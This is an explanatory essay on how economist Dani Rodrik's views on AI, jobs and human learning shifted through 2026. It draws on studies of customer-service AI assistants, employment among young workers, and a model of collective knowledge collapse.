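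Rodrik hopes that technology can reduce these conflicts, and cites the February 2026 paper by Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson. He says they argue that companies may prefer systems that control workers tightly and divide work into narrow tasks. AI could instead give workers more autonomy and a wider range of demanding tasks. This is a stronger argument against relying on transfers than one based only on the number of jobs, because a monthly payment does not change how managers treat the people who still work in a warehouse.

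### Can cash replace a job?

Comparing employed and unemployed people cannot fully settle this, since unhappy people may be more likely to lose their jobs. Hussam, Kelley, Lane and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022) by running an experiment with 745 people in Rohingya refugee camps in Bangladesh. They offered some people paid work, gave others about the same amount of money each week without work, and gave a third group neither. The work improved psychological well-being, but the cash alone did not, even though it was more than four times what recipients usually had in hand in a week. Two-thirds of the workers were willing to keep working for a time without pay.

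The experiment supports Rodrik's claim that work has value beyond income, though not his figure of five or six times the lost earnings. Bangladesh bars the refugees from most formal employment, so joblessness was normal in the camps, yet work still helped. This makes the experiment relevant to a future in which most people have no job. But camps offer very little else to do, and people in a rich country with time and money might find other ways to feel useful.

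Evidence from Europe suggests that some of the harm of unemployment depends on what other people are doing. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) found in British survey data that unemployment hurt people less when their partners or many others in their region were also out of work. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb's *Changing Identity* (2014) found that long-term unemployed people in Germany became more satisfied with life when they officially retired, although their daily lives changed little. Retirement seems to have removed their sense of failing to do what society expected.

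If job loss became the norm, the shame of it would probably fade, but people would still need company, routine and a sense of purpose. Social Europe's *Economics In The Age Of Abundance* is more pessimistic and expects problems of social inclusion to worsen as labor matters less. That seems most likely during a long transition. If half the population still worked, the other half would have no reason to see unemployment as normal. The regions Rodrik associates with populism were in a similar position, because they lost jobs while large cities prospered.

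### When labor loses its value

Rodrik's December 2021 column in Diplomatic Courier cites Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz among the economists who believe that policy can change the direction of technology. They also built a model of when this is worth doing. Steering technology toward workers can raise their wages, but society gives up some output by passing over more productive inventions. Redistribution has drawbacks too, for example when taxes discourage investment, so steering is more useful where the safety net is inefficient. As technology reduces the value of labor, the benefits of steering increase at first, but past a critical threshold they decline and the best policy shifts toward redistribution.

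A much simpler calculation than theirs gives the same pattern. Suppose a country guarantees every worker an income of $40,000 and tops up lower wages with transfers, wasting 50 cents for every dollar it delivers. Steering technology raises wages by a quarter but costs $2,000 per worker in lost output. If the wage without steering is w, the net gain from steering is

0.5 × (the smaller of 40,000 − w and 0.25w) − 2,000

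The part in parentheses is the amount of transfers that steering makes unnecessary.

| Wage without steering | Transfers that steering replaces | Waste avoided | Net gain from steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| $36,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| $32,000 | $8,000 | $4,000 | +$2,000 |
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| $4,000 | $1,000 | $500 | −$1,500 |

Workers who earn $36,000 need little help. Those who earn $4,000 need a great deal, but raising their wage by a quarter adds only $1,000, so almost all of their income still has to come from transfers. If the country wasted only 20 cents per dollar, steering would not be worthwhile at any wage, because it could save at most $1,600.

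This calculation includes only money, but Rodrik argues that jobs provide more than that. If steering also keeps people in jobs they value at $1,500 a year beyond the pay, it breaks even at a wage of $4,000. If that value is above $2,000, steering is worthwhile however low the wage falls. But people may value a job less once a machine can do it for a fraction of the cost and the job exists mainly to benefit the worker. Care work may be an exception, because many patients would still want a person to look after them.

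In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek agrees that jobs provide identity, status and social connections. He favors steering AI in workers' favor for now, partly to buy time. But if machines eventually do almost everything more cheaply than people, he thinks society should gradually phase out work and help people find meaning elsewhere. To share the income, he suggests public stakes in AI companies, or a "Seed Universal Income" that would grow automatically with non-labor income.

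In that situation, most of Rodrik's policy list would no longer work, because it depends on firms needing workers. His 2015 dividend would become more useful. His and Sabel's objection that wealth funds do not ensure productive employment would matter little in an economy with hardly any to offer. But the funds would have to invest early. Buying a tenth of a company worth $100 billion costs $10 billion. If the government waits until AI has made the company worth $1 trillion, the same stake costs $100 billion, and the earlier shareholders have already collected the gain.

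## What changed in Rodrik's view after generative AI arrived?

Rodrik applied his argument about diffusion to language models in July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Focus on Productivity, Not Technology*, which Diplomatic Courier reprinted, he argues that a firm can raise its productivity by hiring selectively, but a country's productivity also depends on the people the best firms never hire, because a country cannot lay off its population.

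His main example is Mexico. The government opened the economy in the 1980s and joined the North American Free Trade Agreement in the 1990s, and manufactured exports and foreign investment boomed. Yet total factor productivity, which compares output with the labor and capital that went into it, fell in the following decades. Rodrik relies on an analysis by the economists Oscar Fentanes and Santiago Levy, who found that global competition made Mexican manufacturing more productive because weak firms closed and many survivors adopted new technology. But manufacturers employed a shrinking share of the workforce. Small informal firms, mostly in services, dominated the rest of the economy, and their productivity fell enough to cancel the gains.

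Fentanes and Levy blame labor and social-insurance rules that encouraged firms to stay informal. Rodrik offers another explanation, that supplying global companies takes so much skill and capital that Mexican manufacturers could not expand cheaply. Whatever the cause, he thinks governments should offer training, business services and public inputs to small service firms instead of concentrating on the most advanced ones. But if the rules reward staying small, help reserved for small firms gives their owners another reason not to grow.

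### Sectors that AI does not reach

Rodrik also expects the effect of language models to depend on diffusion. He cites a commentary by Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang, who argue that AI may do little for construction, face-to-face services and some creative work, and that these could hold back the whole economy. This would be a case of the Baumol cost disease. When one sector becomes more productive, it can pay higher wages, and other employers have to raise pay to keep their staff. Employers whose workers produce no more than before then raise their prices.

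Suppose a country has 100 workers. Half write reports, half care for the elderly, and each produces one unit a day. Households always want equal amounts of both. AI then makes the report writers ten times as productive. About nine workers can now write 91 reports while the other 91 provide care, so the country gets 91 units of each instead of 50. A tenfold improvement in half the economy has raised living standards by 82%. Even if reports took no labor, 100 carers could provide only 100 units, so the gain could not exceed 100%. That is still a large gain, and it would be larger if households accepted more reports in place of some care.

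Three years later, AI was spreading quickly but unevenly. About 20% of US firms use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey cited in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of the evidence by SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. Adoption is highest among technology firms and in information-heavy industries such as finance, and most adopters use AI in only one or two parts of the business.

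### A tool for people with fewer skills

By April 2026, Rodrik was using AI himself. *To Work for Us, AI Must Not Think for Us* describes how it found datasets, ran statistical tests and produced tables with sensible commentary in less than half an hour, work that would take a research assistant several days. In 2023 he had warned that innovation often empowers only highly skilled workers. Now he calls AI "uniquely positioned" to help people with less skill and education, because extra capabilities matter most to those who started with the fewest.

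One of his examples is customer service, for which he links to *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025). The paper studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered technical questions from small businesses. An AI assistant using GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, suggested replies that the agents could use, edit or ignore. Trainers could prepare only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got access in different months, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. The researchers compared the change in each agent's output after getting access with the change over the same period among agents who did not yet have it.

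Access to the assistant raised the number of issues agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. With it, agents two months into the job did as well as unassisted agents with more than six months' experience. The best agents gained little speed, and the quality of their conversations fell slightly. The developer had given extra weight to top performers' chats when training the system, so it probably spread their methods to beginners. Managers decided who got access first, which could inflate the estimated effect if they favored good workers, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found similar effects in a small pilot that chose agents at random.

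Later results are less consistent. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, AI assistance shortened customer-service chats and raised ratings. But it did not reduce how often customers came back within three days, and it disrupted the work of top performers. SIEPR also describes an experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs in which the less skilled ones earned lower revenues and profits with an AI assistant than without it. They tended to follow generic advice that did not suit their businesses, while better performers got more specific suggestions out of the assistant. This is awkward for Rodrik, who also mentions cheap marketing and consulting advice for entrepreneurs as a benefit of AI. The call-center assistant had learned from thousands of conversations about the same kind of problem, whereas a shopkeeper using a general chatbot needs skill to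 judge which advice applies.

### Fewer first jobs

Beginners can benefit from such a tool only if someone hires them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used US payroll data to follow employment by age and occupation. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others, compared with a gap of 15% a year earlier. The gap arose mostly because firms hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

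The declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. Where they use it more to complement workers, employment is flat or rising, which fits Rodrik's distinction between labor-replacing and labor-complementing technology. But customer service is among the occupations where young people's employment fell. A tool that makes a beginner 30% more productive can also let a company handle the same number of calls with fewer beginners.

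AI may not explain the whole gap, which shrinks when the researchers account for education and is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. SIEPR notes that hiring in exposed occupations began to fall after the Federal Reserve started raising interest rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Once Brynjolfsson and his co-authors controlled for such factors, the decline among beginners became notable only in 2024, when better models and wider use by firms made AI a more plausible cause. Johnston and Makridis, cited in Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), found instead that employment had risen in sectors more exposed to AI.

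In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied US unemployment from June to August 2026, when new graduates enter the job market. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The conclusion held when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking. This is consistent with a fall in graduate employment in occupations exposed to AI, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop is missing from an exposed occupation but is not unemployed. By Rodrik's standard, this may still be the loss of a good job.

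French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, a paper by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that France's central bank published in October 2026, found that permanent hires of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others since late 2022. It found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

The US payroll study also found that young people lost ground in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures. Employment grew among experienced workers in jobs that depend on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. Firms that hire fewer beginners now may therefore be short of experienced workers later.

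### Why good advice could weaken learning

Rodrik considers the displacement of human thought an even greater risk than job loss. He fears that cognitive offloading, or letting a tool do a person's thinking, will weaken our collective ability to think and our incentive to learn. He draws on an economic model from *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026).

In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and facts about the particular case. A doctor has to know how a disease works and what is wrong with this patient, and can learn about both by studying the case. But the doctor's reward comes from treating the patient, while any general insight mostly benefits other doctors, which makes it a positive externality. Similarly, a programmer who fixes a rare bug gets a working program, but explaining the solution on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer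 site, mainly helps strangers.

Now suppose AI gives accurate advice about each patient. Doctors have less to gain from studying cases themselves, so they study less. Their patients may still get better treatment, but doctors contribute fewer general insights, and existing knowledge becomes outdated as new diseases and treatments appear. Once general knowledge declines, studying individual cases becomes less useful too, so the next generation of doctors has even less reason to do it.

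In simplified notation, the stock of general knowledge changes like this:

next period's stock = 1 / (1/(X + E) + d)

where X is the current stock, E is what everyone's learning adds and d is how quickly the world changes. If d is 0.1 and X is 5, people have to add 5 each period to keep the stock at 5. If AI advice cuts their contribution to 2, the stock falls to about 4.1 in the next period. It would level off at about 3.6 if people kept adding 2, but in the model they learn less as the stock falls.

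Whether the decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to a smaller reward for learning. This response, called the elasticity of effort, is roughly the percentage by which people reduce their effort when the reward falls by 1%. When little general knowledge is left, halving it reduces the effort needed to maintain it by three quarters and the reward for effort by about 29%.

| Elasticity of effort | Effort people still make after the stock halves | Effort needed to maintain the stock | Result |
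|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | Knowledge recovers |
| 4 | 25% | 25% | Borderline |
| 6 | 12.5% | 25% | Knowledge keeps shrinking |

When the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge disappears if its stock starts below a critical level, or from any starting level once AI advice is accurate enough. Below 4, more accurate advice still reduces general knowledge but does not eliminate it.

In their basic model, Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that AI discovers no general knowledge and that facts about a case are worthless without such knowledge. They relax the first assumption in an extension. If AI produces some general knowledge, the total stock never reaches zero, although better personal advice still lowers it.

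*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the model's key elasticity, which is how strongly effort responds to reward. Complete collapse requires a value above 4, a strong response in which a 10% smaller reward cuts effort by more than a third. Effort probably responds much less in professions with compulsory training. In the blog post *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins argues that the result would change if generations overlapped, as they do in real life, instead of each one replacing the last. Complete collapse therefore looks unlikely across a whole society, and Rodrik himself calls it "only a theoretical possibility for now". Some erosion of general knowledge is more plausible because it does not require such a high elasticity.

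### Do people learn less when they use AI?

Acemoglu and colleagues cite several studies that suggest this. Kosmyna and co-authors found in 2025 that people who wrote essays with ChatGPT were worse at remembering their own arguments. But remembering one essay is a limited test of what someone can learn over several years.

In the customer-service study, by contrast, agents who had been using the software were still more productive when it failed unexpectedly than before they first got access. The gains were largest among those who had followed its suggestions most closely, so they had apparently learned from it. An essay writer can hand the whole task to AI, but these agents still had to run the conversation and could see how customers reacted to each suggestion. Whether people learn from AI may therefore depend a good deal on how much of the work they still do themselves.

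However, the agents probably learned what their best colleagues already knew, whereas the model is about where new knowledge comes from. The top agents followed the assistant's suggestions more often over time, even though this made their conversations slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that future versions of the system may have fewer original solutions to learn from.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites research showing that public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow has fallen by 25%. Some of the missing posts would probably have repeated old questions, so the loss of useful knowledge is likely smaller. But when a chatbot helps someone solve a new problem, the answer stays in a private conversation, where others with the same problem cannot find it.

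### Norms, disclosure and regulation

To protect human thought, Rodrik proposes that researchers disclose in detail how they used AI, and that decisions on publication and promotion strongly favor "products of the human mind". He suggests that groups such as the Partnership on AI could develop general principles. He also calls for new government regulation but doesn't say what it should require.

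Disclosure alone would not give anyone more reason to learn, although the promotion rule might. But if admitting to AI use hurts researchers' careers, they have a reason to understate it, and reviewers would struggle to check. Rodrik himself says that the line between applying thought to a problem and thought itself is "already fuzzy". His specific proposals also cover only researchers, while in the model anyone who learns by solving a problem, including doctors and programmers, contributes to general knowledge.

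The model's remedy is much more drastic. MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) describes temporarily banning AI that gives personal recommendations, so that public knowledge can recover, and then permanently capping its accuracy. Today's patients would get worse advice than AI could give them, for the sake of future patients. Rodrik does not endorse the cap. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* calls this approach politically infeasible and recommends better ways to pool human knowledge that people have checked. Better pooling also raises welfare in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, without making anyone's advice worse.

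### Who chooses the research question?

In April, Rodrik still saw choosing and framing research questions as his "own prerogative" and the main source of his competitive advantage. But he already felt some pressure on that role because the AI tools he used were suggesting what to study next.

In autumn 2026, AI systems proved several famous mathematical conjectures. Mathematicians had posed these problems, often decades earlier, so the proofs are not direct evidence that AI can choose a good question. But solving a hard problem usually involves finding the right smaller questions, which makes it harder to argue that only people can frame problems. A computer can check a proof, but no such check exists for whether an economic question is worth asking, which depends partly on what people care about.

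Faster analysis also changes the value of choosing carefully which ideas to test. When each test took several days, a researcher who chose well saved a lot of time. When a test takes half an hour, a researcher can try twenty ideas and keep whichever works. Good judgment then matters less for choosing ideas and more for evaluating the results, because at the usual 5% threshold, twenty tests of ideas that are all wrong will produce one false finding on average.

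Researchers can lose some of their independence even if they keep the final say. SIEPR cites a finding by Hao and co-authors that scientists who adopt AI publish more papers, but that adoption reduces the total number of topics studied. Rodrik's prerogative therefore looks less secure than it did in April, mainly because coming up with a plausible question may no longer be a rare skill.

### How far did the view move?

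Rodrik hoped that AI could help less skilled workers even before ChatGPT. In 2020 he imagined AI systems that would let nurses do some of physicians' work, but in 2026 he described such gains as something existing tools already provide. He still worried about employers, having warned a month earlier that companies might prefer AI that controls workers tightly.

The larger change is that Rodrik now fears the loss of human thought more than the loss of jobs. He ranks them this way because of how bad the outcome could be, since the evidence of harm to learning is no stronger than the evidence of harm to young workers. This fear complicates his advice from 2023, when he saw a danger that AI would stay inside a few leading firms and wanted to help everyone else catch up. In the knowledge-collapse model, harm comes from people who use AI successfully. Helping every small firm adopt an accurate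 AI adviser would narrow the productivity gap, but it would also give many more people a reason to stop learning. To avoid this, a government could favor tools like the call-center assistant, which left the agents in charge of the conversation, and pay for public places to share what users learn.
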